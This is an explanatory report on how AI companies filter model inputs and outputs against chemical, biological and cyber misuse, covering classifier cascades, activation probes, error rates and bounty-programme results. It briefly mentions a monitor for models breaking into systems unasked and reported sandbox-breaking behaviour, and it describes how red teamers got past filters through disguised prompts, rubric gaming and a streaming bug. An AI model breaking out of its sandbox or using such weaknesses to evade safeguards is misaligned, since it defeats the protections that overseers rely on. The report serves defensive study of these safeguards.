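# Input and output filtering of AI systems: how well it stops weapons and cyber misuse, and where it fails

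## What are input and output filters, and how is their performance measured?

Input and output filters are automated checks that AI companies place around a language model, the program that writes a chatbot's replies. An input filter checks what the user sends, before or while the model answers. An output filter checks what the model writes, often while the model is still writing. Companies filter for many kinds of misuse, but the strictest filters at the leading laboratories mostly aim to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

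Most filters are classifiers, models that score text for membership in a category such as "helps make a biological weapon". The filter acts when the score passes a set threshold. Scoring is hard in weapons and cybersecurity because harmful and harmless requests often look alike. A vaccine team needs much of the same virology as a weapon maker, and a program that finds holes in a company's network is equally useful to the company's testers and its attackers. People in the field call such knowledge dual use.

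### The path of a request

Suppose a graduate student uploads a paper on a respiratory virus to a chatbot and asks for a summary of its methods.

The first check runs on the input. OpenAI described its version in the July 2025 safety report for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates software for the user. A fast classifier checks only whether a text is about biology. The student's text is, so a slower model reasons about it and classifies it as help with weapons, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, or none of these. The two checks cover user messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Engineers use the term cascade for a check that needs little compute paired with one that needs more. Some newer filters judge the question and answer together, or read the model's internal states instead of its text.

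Input filters can check more than the user's typed question. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, classifiers review everything the model reads, including stored memory, search results and attached files, according to the company's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. An attached PDF can therefore set off the filter even when the question is harmless.

If no input filter flags the prompt, the model writes its answer and the output filter scores it. Some forbidden material can reach users even when this check works. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT agent might briefly show users forbidden biological details in the running display of its steps before the filter blocks the final answer. It judged that these details would rarely be specific enough to do harm.

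Developers may also check conversations after they end, which is called offline monitoring. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that these monitors can use more computation and make fewer mistakes because no user is waiting, though they come too late to stop the answer in question. Late detection is still useful if the harm is slow. OpenAI expected that anyone using its agent to build a biological weapon would have to keep coming back for weeks or months, which leaves time to ban the account and, in extreme cases, to tell the police. The company tested this by sending two days of traffic from its own red teamers, whom it had asked to defeat the safeguards, through the review process. Every tester active on those days landed in the high-risk queue, and staff banned them all. The result is reassuring about people who push hard for dangerous answers, but it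 is weaker evidence that the process would catch someone patient who asks a little at a time.

When a filter fires, the company can do one of several things:

- block the request before the model writes anything;
- stop the answer partway through;
- fall back, which means sending the request to a less capable model;
- let the answer stand and flag the conversation for review.

Mistaken flags are less disruptive when a less capable model answers the blocked request, an arrangement called fallback. In Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, blocked cybersecurity requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). On the earlier Fable models, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that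 answered. The reasoning is that the danger comes from what the strongest model can do and weaker ones can't. Opus 5 has no fallback for biology because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks, while the stronger Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's private reasoning outright, with no fallback, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

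### Filters and refusal training

A chatbot may decline to explain how to make nerve gas because a filter blocked the exchange or because the model itself refused. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples until it tends to decline harmful requests. A filter leaves the model unchanged and controls only which text gets through.

A developer can retrain a filter in response to a new attack without changing the main model. But the filter works only where the developer runs it, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, gets the refusal training without the developer's filters.

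Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without input and output classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The model alone blocked 14% of them, and the model with classifiers blocked more than 95%. Anthropic filled the set with the attacks that worked best on current models, so the 14% doesn't show how often Claude refused plain harmful requests. The test also didn't include people adapting their attacks as they went.

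Refusal training has improved since. Without help from filters, the model behind ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9% of prompts from red teamers with doctorates in relevant fields, and to 96.9% of a harder-than-usual sample resembling real traffic. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, a later model, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results come from different tests, all OpenAI's own, so they can't be ranked against one another. In each test, the model would still have helped with about 3% to 12% of requests unless another safeguard stopped it.

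Stacking the two makes sense if attacks that defeat one tend not to defeat the other. Some evidence supports this. FAR.AI, a safety research group, spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses, each of which let attacks through some of the layers but not all. The layers aren't fully independent, though, because the classifiers are often language models too, and a prompt that confuses one language model may well confuse another.

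### From word lists to classifiers

The first filters on the internet were lists of forbidden words. A list is easy to run and inspect, but it can block a breast cancer forum along with pornography, and it misses any insult that isn't on it. Trained classifiers, which score whole passages, gradually replaced lists, and some companies offered classifiers as a service. Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, launched Perspective in 2017 to score online comments for toxicity, and OpenAI opened a moderation service to developers in 2022. Guard models came next. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is a language model that reads a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe under a written list of categories.

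These tools dealt mostly with abusive or illegal content. The leading laboratories adopted their 2025 filters because of what they judged their models might be able to do. Anthropic had committed to stronger protections once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make, obtain or use CBRN weapons. According to its announcement of the change, it had released every model until May 2025 under baseline protections that included refusal training. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the level requiring stronger protections, though it hadn't established that it had. It put the classifiers in place as a precaution, at first only for biological weapons.

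OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its own policy, and did the same weeks later for the reasoning version of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. By September OpenAI had rated Astra a level higher, "Critical". Anthropic has postponed some launches because its protections against misuse weren't strong enough, as Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported just after the company went public in November 2026.

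### Two errors and one threshold

A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the filter flags, like the student's summary, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses.

Which cases count as errors depends on what the filter is for. Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 4 target extended help with the long, failure-prone work of making a weapon. They aren't meant to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin, although they often do. By Anthropic's definition, the filter hasn't failed if a journalist gets that formula out of a chatbot, though the journalist may report that it has. Two published error rates labeled "CBRN" may therefore measure different things.

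Once the definition is fixed, the threshold determines the balance between the two kinds of error. Lowering the threshold makes the filter act on weaker signs, so it misses fewer harmful requests but flags more harmless ones. Raising it has the opposite effect. Reducing both errors at once requires a classifier whose scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones more cleanly.

OpenAI made this choice with ChatGPT agent. It set the threshold of its first, topical classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related text. In testing, the classifier's recall, the share of biology-related text it caught, was 96.0%. Its precision, the share of flagged text that really was about biology, was 73.7%. The wrong flags did little damage because they only sent harmless text on to a second model. That model had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on deliberately difficult cases that biology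 experts had labelled by hand. OpenAI said it had favoured recall and that the system would sometimes block safe uses. Some filters go further and include a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose.

A filter may block fewer requests because it has a higher threshold, a narrower definition of harm or a better classifier, so the number of blocks alone isn't enough to tell which change a company made. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. It also says that the safeguards are as robust as before, which would point to better classifiers, but confirming that requires a separate test of what gets through.

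### Why most flags are wrong

The most harmful requests are rare, so even when a filter has low error rates, most of its flags can be wrong. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It would correctly flag 95 conversations and wrongly flag about 5,000, so under 2% of its flags would be correct.

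Even if the filter caught all 100, still just under 2% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the wrong flags by 90% instead would raise that share to about 16%. The table shows how moving the threshold might change the same filter's results. The middle row is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations caught | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
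|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| High | 80 | 20 | about 500 | 14% |

Whether 5,000 wrong flags are tolerable depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag only sends the request to a slightly weaker model, most people would probably accept that many errors to stop 95 attempts at a weapon. If every flag led to an account ban, 98 of every 100 people banned would be innocent. The milder and more reversible an automatic action is, the easier it is to defend. Anthropic applies similar logic to billing. When it blocks a request before any output, it charges the user only in categories such as biology, where it says its false positive rates are lowest.

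Human review has the same problem. At ten minutes a conversation, 5,095 flags are about 850 hours of work, or five months for one person, who would read about 53 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Reviewers therefore need a way to narrow down the flags first. A more careful automated check can help, and so can an account's history, since a dozen flags might be much stronger evidence of misuse than one. But wrong flags aren't spread randomly across accounts. A professional virologist will set off a biology filter repeatedly, and on a simple count of flags will look much like the person the reviewers are trying to find.

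On a test set that is half harmful, more than 99.9% of the same filter's flags would be correct. Precision measured on such a set, or on OpenAI's hand-picked hard cases, therefore doesn't show how precise a filter will be on ordinary traffic.

False positive rates this small are hard to measure. When Anthropic checked its classifiers against a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which the company could not distinguish from chance. Across 10 million conversations, the same rate would mean 38,000 extra refusals. A rate of 0.05% would have produced only two or three extra refusals in the sample.

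False negatives are harder to measure. The example assumes that 100 conversations were harmful, but no company knows that number for its own traffic. A company can send its own harmful requests through red teaming and count how many get through, or use offline monitoring to find some of what the live filter missed. Harmful conversations missed by both the live filter and offline monitoring are not counted.

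## How is a modern filter built?

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and real conversations about making weapons are too rare to supply many harmful ones. In January 2025 Anthropic published a method that uses a language model to generate the examples from plain-language rules about what the filter should allow and forbid. Anthropic calls the rules a constitution and the filters Constitutional Classifiers. It published a redesign in January 2026 that is harder to get past and needs about 3.5% as much computing power.

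### From written rules to training data

The constitution for Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter has a forbidden part and a permitted part. The forbidden part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponizing any Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as evading export controls and supplier screening. The permitted part lists dozens of harmless chemistry topics, such as common medications, cooking and school laboratory procedures. It also lists crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as forging money. Without such examples, the classifier might learn to flag anything that sounds criminal, when it is meant to catch only chemical weapons.

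The rules become training data in five steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to help but not to refuse, writes requests that span the categories in both parts.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model discards any accidental refusals.
3. Further processing varies the examples without changing their meaning, for instance by translating them, paraphrasing them or wrapping them in jailbreaks.
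4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones, including some that run over several turns.
5. Anthropic adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text, which it gets from outside contractors and not from its users, to keep false positives down.

Anthropic then fine-tunes a language model on the result, which means training an existing model further for this one task. The classifiers it tested on real traffic were fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

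When the list of permitted content was left out of the constitution, the classifiers caught fewer attacks, presumably because Anthropic had to raise the threshold to limit false positives. An early prototype, tuned for robustness above all, refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai chatbot. The company then lengthened the permitted list, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. With the same CBRN rules, the improved method refused about 1.74%.

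Larger classifiers and more training data also helped, but Anthropic found that weak attack examples could make a classifier worse. It therefore recommends checking that each generated jailbreak gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

This approach is attractive because anyone at the company can read the rules to see what the filter is supposed to do, and can extend it by editing a list and generating new data. Its weakness is that models write the training examples, so the examples are only as varied as those models can make them. In 2026, Anthropic still listed training data that better resembles real traffic as one possible improvement.

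### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Anthropic's 2025 output classifier gives a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the answer stops as soon as the score passes the threshold. Chatbots show an answer as they write it, so a filter that waited for the end would either delay every answer or act after the user had read it.

Training such a classifier is awkward because the label applies to the complete answer, but the classifier has to score an unfinished one. Anthropic compares the score at each token with the label of the whole answer, so the classifier learns to predict from the text so far whether the full text will be harmful.

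A filter can't take back a decision to stop, so its behavior depends on the highest score so far, and ideally training would use this running maximum. But then the classifier would learn only from the highest-scoring token, and training tended to become unstable. Anthropic started with the plain score at each token and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

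A filter that checks an answer as it is being written can block it too late, after the user has already seen harmful text. Anthropic tested for this with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of them when it could judge the full text. For each answer that the output classifier had blocked, Anthropic then kept only the text up to the token where the classifier would have fired, and had a language model judge it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, that text was already harmful. Late blocks therefore add about a third to the 3.3% that the system missed outright, a modest increase that a test on finished answers would not detect.

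Ordinary software bugs can defeat a filter. During Anthropic's public red-teaming programme, one participant seemed to have broken the system, but only because of a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had fired. Anthropic has since listed reliable infrastructure as a separate security requirement.

### Judging question and answer together

The 2025 input classifier checked only the prompt, and the output classifier checked only the response. Further red teaming at Anthropic revealed weaknesses in both. Some harmful prompts could be recognised only once the model had started to respond, and some harmful responses looked harmless when read without the prompt.

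A filter that reads only the model's reply can't always tell whether the reply is harmful. "Use the second one, but double it" could be about a cake recipe or a poison, and nobody can tell which without seeing the question. If the filter flags every vague reply, it will block many harmless ones.

Anthropic's replacement is an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt before the model starts writing and then keeps scoring the prompt together with the growing answer. Anthropic used its existing input classifier for this, without special training, after finding that it worked well on whole exchanges. In red teaming, the rate of serious breaches per query fell by about half.

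In the older design, a small model read the answers. In the newer one, a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 reads both the prompt and the answer, so filtering takes 1.5 times as much computing power. The increase would be larger if the classifier had to reprocess the prompt each time the answer grew, but the system stores that work and reuses it.

### Cheap checks first

Most conversations are about things like homework or spreadsheets and don't need a careful check. Anthropic therefore turned to a cascade, in which a small model checks every exchange and a larger one checks only the suspicious ones. A mistaken flag from the small model only leads to a second review, as with OpenAI's topic check, so Anthropic could set the small model's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of its red-teaming examples. About 10% of traffic went on to the larger model.

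In this version, the smaller classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one. Running the smaller classifier on everything and the larger one on a tenth of the traffic would therefore take 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger one on everything. Filtering used 27.8% as much compute as the 2025 design, and 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Anthropic attributes a threefold saving to its newer second-stage classifier alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else, including the cascade.

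The first check accounted for 0.33 of the remaining 0.43 units of compute, or 77%. Making the careful classifier more efficient would have saved little, so Anthropic needed a first check that used almost no compute.

### Reading the model's internal numbers

As a language model processes a token, it computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers. These numbers, its activations, encode what the model has extracted from the text so far. Normally the computer uses them once and throws them away. An activation probe is a small formula that turns them into a score:

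p = σ(w · a + b)

*a* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* is an equally long list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Adding *b* gives a raw score, or logit, which can be any number. The function σ converts the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of −4 becomes about 2%. Training finds values of *w* and *b* that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Anthropic's probe uses activations from all the model's layers because versions with fewer layers let more attacks through.

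One odd token can make the logit jump, and a single false alarm is enough to cut off an answer, so Anthropic averages the logit over 16 tokens during training. Suppose fifteen tokens score −4 and one stray token scores 8. Alone, the stray token would give a probability of 99.97%. The average is −3.25, which gives about 4%, and the answer continues. Much shorter and much longer windows both worked less well. In live use, Anthropic instead uses a running average that blends in each new logit, so that the server has to store only one number per conversation.

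Labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe scores each token, which again causes a problem in training. If two conversations have the same harmless opening but only one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would treat that opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other. This would push the probe towards a score of 50% on harmless text.

Anthropic's solution is to weight tokens unequally in training. Each token's weight is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the tokens' logits (a softmax). With logits of −4, −4 and 3, the third token gets 99.8% of the weight. In the dangerous conversation, training concentrates on the passage that already looks dangerous and leaves the opening alone. In a harmless conversation, a high logit is a mistake, and because it carries nearly all the weight, training corrects it strongly. On probes, this method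 beat the running maximum Anthropic used in 2025.

The probe is cheap because the main model has already done the expensive part. Anthropic illustrates this with a model that has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or two per parameter. The probe needs about one twenty-thousandth as many.

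The probe also performed surprisingly well when Anthropic tested it on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges from people whose attempts were kept out of the training data. It let through fewer attacks than the small classifier from the earlier cascade and almost matched one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, Anthropic counted an attack as stopped if the classifier fired anywhere in the answer, even late, which may make all the results look better than they are. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so a company that let it block requests on its own would turn away more people with legitimate scientific questions.

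### The finished system and its cost

In the final design, a probe scores every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system adds the two logits, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45. For example, a mildly suspicious probe logit of 2 and a reassuring classifier logit of −4 would combine to −0.7, which is below even odds. Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic found that this pair beat a pair of separate classifiers that used more compute.

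In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, about 5.5% of traffic reached the larger classifier. The table compares the four designs.

| Design | What runs on each exchange | Computing cost, relative to the 2025 design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One Haiku-sized model | 150% | 0.038% |
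| Two-model cascade | A small model, then a Haiku-sized model for about 10% | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | A probe, then a Haiku-sized model for about 5.5% | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The original classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nearly all of that came from reading prompts, since the average conversation in Anthropic's sample had about 19,300 input tokens and only 600 output tokens. Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the added cost depends on which chatbot is being guarded, but correcting for this would not plausibly close the gap.

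The evidence for fewer refusals is weaker than the evidence for the saving in computing power. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in its first paper to 0.05%. But when it rebuilt the 2025 design for this comparison, the refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the drop was about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-model cascade refused less than the final system did. The designs guarded different models at different times, so small differences may not mean much.

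### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google also uses probes in its Gemini chatbot, in this case against cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind developed them. Unlike Anthropic's exchange classifier, these probes check only the input. The researchers leave probes on outputs to future work, so they did not test for harm that becomes visible only in the answer.

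The researchers' main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, the size of a large software project, and training probes on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. So they trained on short prompts, but the resulting probes often failed on long ones. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens barely change an average over a million.

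Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt instead causes too many false alarms. One probe of this type caught every harmful long prompt but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages. It missed 3% of harmful long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless ones, even though its training data contained no long prompts. Anthropic's smoothing over 16 tokens is similar, though Anthropic presents it mainly as protection against stray spikes.

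Google's version of the cascade uses two thresholds. The system passes prompts whose probe score is below the lower threshold and flags those above the higher one. It sends only the prompts in between, about 8%, to a language model. On Google's tests, this did slightly better than having Gemini 2.5 Flash check every prompt, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. That is lower than you'd expect from 8% of prompts, presumably because the ones sent to the language model were mostly short. The error bars are wide, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade works about as well and is far cheaper.

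The two companies' cascades differ in how much they rely on the probe. Anthropic lets it raise suspicion but never block an exchange by itself, which makes sense given its false alarms on science. Google lets the probe decide alone when its score is very high or very low. In setting the threshold, Google's researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, and as 25 times worse than a false alarm on a harmless security question. Such a filter will raise few false alarms for most users but more for security professionals.

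Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representation of a request. Google's results are mixed. Its chosen probe missed 2.4% of a set of existing jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. When another model wrote new prompts to disguise each attack, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The probe's training data contained neither kind of prompt. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

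Researchers are still finding ways to improve probes with little extra computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests inserting a 29-token classification instruction after the user's message and applying the probe at the end of the instruction. This consistently improved detection on benchmarks not used to train the probe. Even instructions with meaningless placeholder labels helped. Naming the real categories, malicious and benign, helped more at the very low false positive rates that a company needs in practice, at least on two of the models tested.

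### Instructions instead of training

A company can also build a filter without training a classifier, by giving a capable language model the written policy and the conversation and asking whether the conversation breaks the policy. The company can then change the filter by editing the policy, without generating new data or retraining a classifier, which helps it respond quickly to a new threat.

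Anthropic first used prompted models as filters, then switched to fine-tuned ones, which let it systematically correct weaknesses as red teamers found them and use a smaller model. In its 2025 comparison, it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a filter with instructions alone, with a request to reason before deciding, and with 32 worked examples. The pair of fine-tuned Haiku classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of these, added fewer refusals and cost less. The cost difference came partly from the size of the models, and the version that reasoned first also wrote over 200 tokens of reasoning for each check.

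Instructions worked better in Google's tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a fixed prompt had the lowest weighted error of any single classifier that Kramár and colleagues tested, 2.04% against 2.64% for their chosen probe. They say language models handle unfamiliar kinds of input better than probes do. They also tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement.

These results don't really conflict, because Google compared instructions with probes and Anthropic compared them with fine-tuned language models. Cost is also less of an obstacle to using a policy-reading model than it was, at least for a company that already has a cascade. Google's researchers point out that having a model about as capable as the chatbot check every prompt could double the cost of running the chatbot. Having it check one prompt in twelve would add much less.

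### OpenAI's topic check and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's biology filter, in the version used for ChatGPT agent, is also a cascade. Its lightweight first check detects only whether the text is about biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of a harmful exchange. The topic of a text is much easier to define and detect than harm, and an attacker can't get past the check by disguising harmful intent if the text is still recognisably about biology. But the reasoning model behind it then has to do all the sorting of harmful biology from harmless, including for every biology student and doctor.

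OpenAI started with the reasoning model. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reported that the company had put a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" on its earlier o3 and o4-mini models to spot prompts about dangerous materials and have the model withhold its advice. OpenAI's method also relied more on specialists than Anthropic's synthetic one does. Trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped create and check its evaluation data, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025).

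For its newest models, OpenAI has paid more attention to how filters work with other safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompt. It has also trained the model with a stricter setting that it can switch on for accounts that look risky. With this setting on, the model refuses most of the dual-use security work it would otherwise do.

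Monitoring covers accounts as well as conversations because a patient attacker can split a project into steps that are each allowed and spread them across sessions, products and even several accounts. An exchange classifier can catch an answer that is recognizably harmful only when read with its question, but not a project that is recognizably harmful only when read with earlier conversations. OpenAI says it now gives its monitoring systems more context for high-risk users, though it doesn't publish how much.

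OpenAI has added another monitor that reads the model's private reasoning and actions in real time whenever the model uses tools. It targets harmful behaviour by the model itself, such as breaking into a system nobody asked it to touch, so it isn't a misuse filter in the usual sense. It does show how much computing overhead a company will accept when the stakes are high enough. OpenAI describes the overhead as significant, while Anthropic has worked to reduce the overhead of its own misuse filters to about 1%.

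Separate filters are also useful because a new model isn't always better behaved than the last. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card as saying that the company adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries after jailbreak resistance had slipped. An external classifier can stay in place when the model changes because it reads text, whichever model wrote it. A probe reads a model's internal numbers, which mean something different in a different model, so each new model needs a new probe that the company has to test before relying on it.

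## How well do filters stop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse?

Filters work best on subjects where experts can write down what to forbid, the forbidden part is small, and few ordinary users need it. CBRN weapons nearly meet all three conditions. Anthropic's chemical-weapons rules start from a treaty's list of controlled chemicals, and almost nobody using a chatbot for work or school wants to make those chemicals, so a filter can be strict without affecting many ordinary users. Anthropic's final 2026 design refused about one in 2,000 requests in ordinary traffic.

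Filters can also be useful here even if they leak some answers. Someone without training who wants to make a weapon needs help with a long series of steps and can't tell good advice from bad. Anthropic argues that a model gives such a person significant help only if its answers are reliable, cover nearly every question that comes up and go into specific detail. Its tests therefore look for universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on most of the harmful questions in a domain, and treat a single leaked answer as a minor failure. That is reasonable for novices, but a trained chemist who is stuck on one step may need only one answer.

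Biology is harder to filter with written rules. Several countries tried to turn botulinum toxin into a weapon, and doctors inject tiny amounts of it to treat migraine. Experts can list the known biological weapons and the work involved in making them, but they can't write a rule that sorts the rest of biology by purpose, because a legitimate researcher and a malicious one may send the same text.

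### Measuring an answer against an unguarded model

Attackers often get partial answers, so testers need to measure how much dangerous information those answers contain. Anthropic compares them with answers to the same questions from a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards. A language model turns the helpful-only answers into a checklist of the key information they tend to contain, and a grading model counts how many items on the list appear in the attacker's answer. In Anthropic's bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to break the system, an answer succeeds if it earns at least half of the helpful-only model's average score.

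In one published example, an answer in French earned 6 of 12 points. If the unguarded answers averaged 10 points, the pass mark would be 5, and the French answer would count as a success.

Requiring only half the points sets a low bar for the attacker, which makes the test strict on the filter. But an answer can earn half the points and still be useless because it leaves out an essential step, and a long answer tends to earn more points because it covers more. Anthropic acknowledges that its grader had trouble telling harmless knowledge from usable instructions. It also chose questions that revealed nothing dangerous, since it was giving them to hundreds of strangers. That probably ruled out the most specific questions a weapon maker would ask.

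### The 2025 prototype and its public demonstration

Anthropic ran its first large test through HackerOne, a company that organises bounty programmes for security flaws. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 were active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the filter at least three times. Anthropic gave participants ten CBRN questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all of them. It estimates from usage logs that the active participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It paid out $95,000.

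None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the unguarded model's detail to count, and nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required about the same detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

The questions varied a lot in difficulty. Four reports answered the hardest at half detail, and more than 30 answered the easiest. A programme with ten easy questions could have found a universal jailbreak against the same filter.

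This was also the early prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and a filter that strict should stop most questions about weapons. According to Anthropic, the best-scoring reports mostly gamed the rubric by using harmless-sounding versions of the questions or getting very long answers, and many were less useful than their scores suggest. This reflects well on the filter, but it makes the 4,720 hours of attacks harder to interpret, because some of that time went into beating the grader, which a real weapon maker would have no reason to do.

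To find out which safeguard did the work, Anthropic took a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts and sent them to several versions of the system:

| Version | Share of prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and an input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

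The filters made a large difference on these prompts, while refusal training made little. Surprisingly, the model in the first row gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time, even though it refuses nothing. Anthropic's explanation is that the attackers had changed their questions so much to get past the filter that they were no longer asking for anything very harmful.

Disguises can also make the model worse at the task. Anthropic later measured this on Claude Opus 4 with graduate-level science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that had beaten the 2025 filters. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over chance under the milder attack and about 15% under the harsher one. Anthropic doesn't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers can find disguises that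 reduce accuracy less.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and challenged the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried. The 339 who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours on it, across more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline universal, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

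Two features of the contest helped the attackers. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real weapon maker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated persistent users and retrained the classifiers. But it announced the cash prizes only on the third day, so there was no money to win for two of the five days that the classifiers resisted attack. The demonstration suggests that a crowd of motivated amateurs can break such a filter in about a week if the developer doesn't respond to their attacks.

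### Did the 2026 redesign stop more attacks?

The four designs that Anthropic compared in 2026 went through further bounty programmes, with eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Anthropic counted what it calls high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning jailbreaks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions at half detail or better. It divided this count by the number of attempts because some designs faced far more attempts than others.

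| Design | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Bypasses per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-model cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final system's rate is a little over a quarter of the old system's, and Anthropic calls it the most robust of the four. But the rate is based on a single bypass, found during an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the counts alone, assuming that bypasses occur at random at a steady rate. With one bypass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the old system's 0.019.

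If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The result suggests an improvement but does not establish one.

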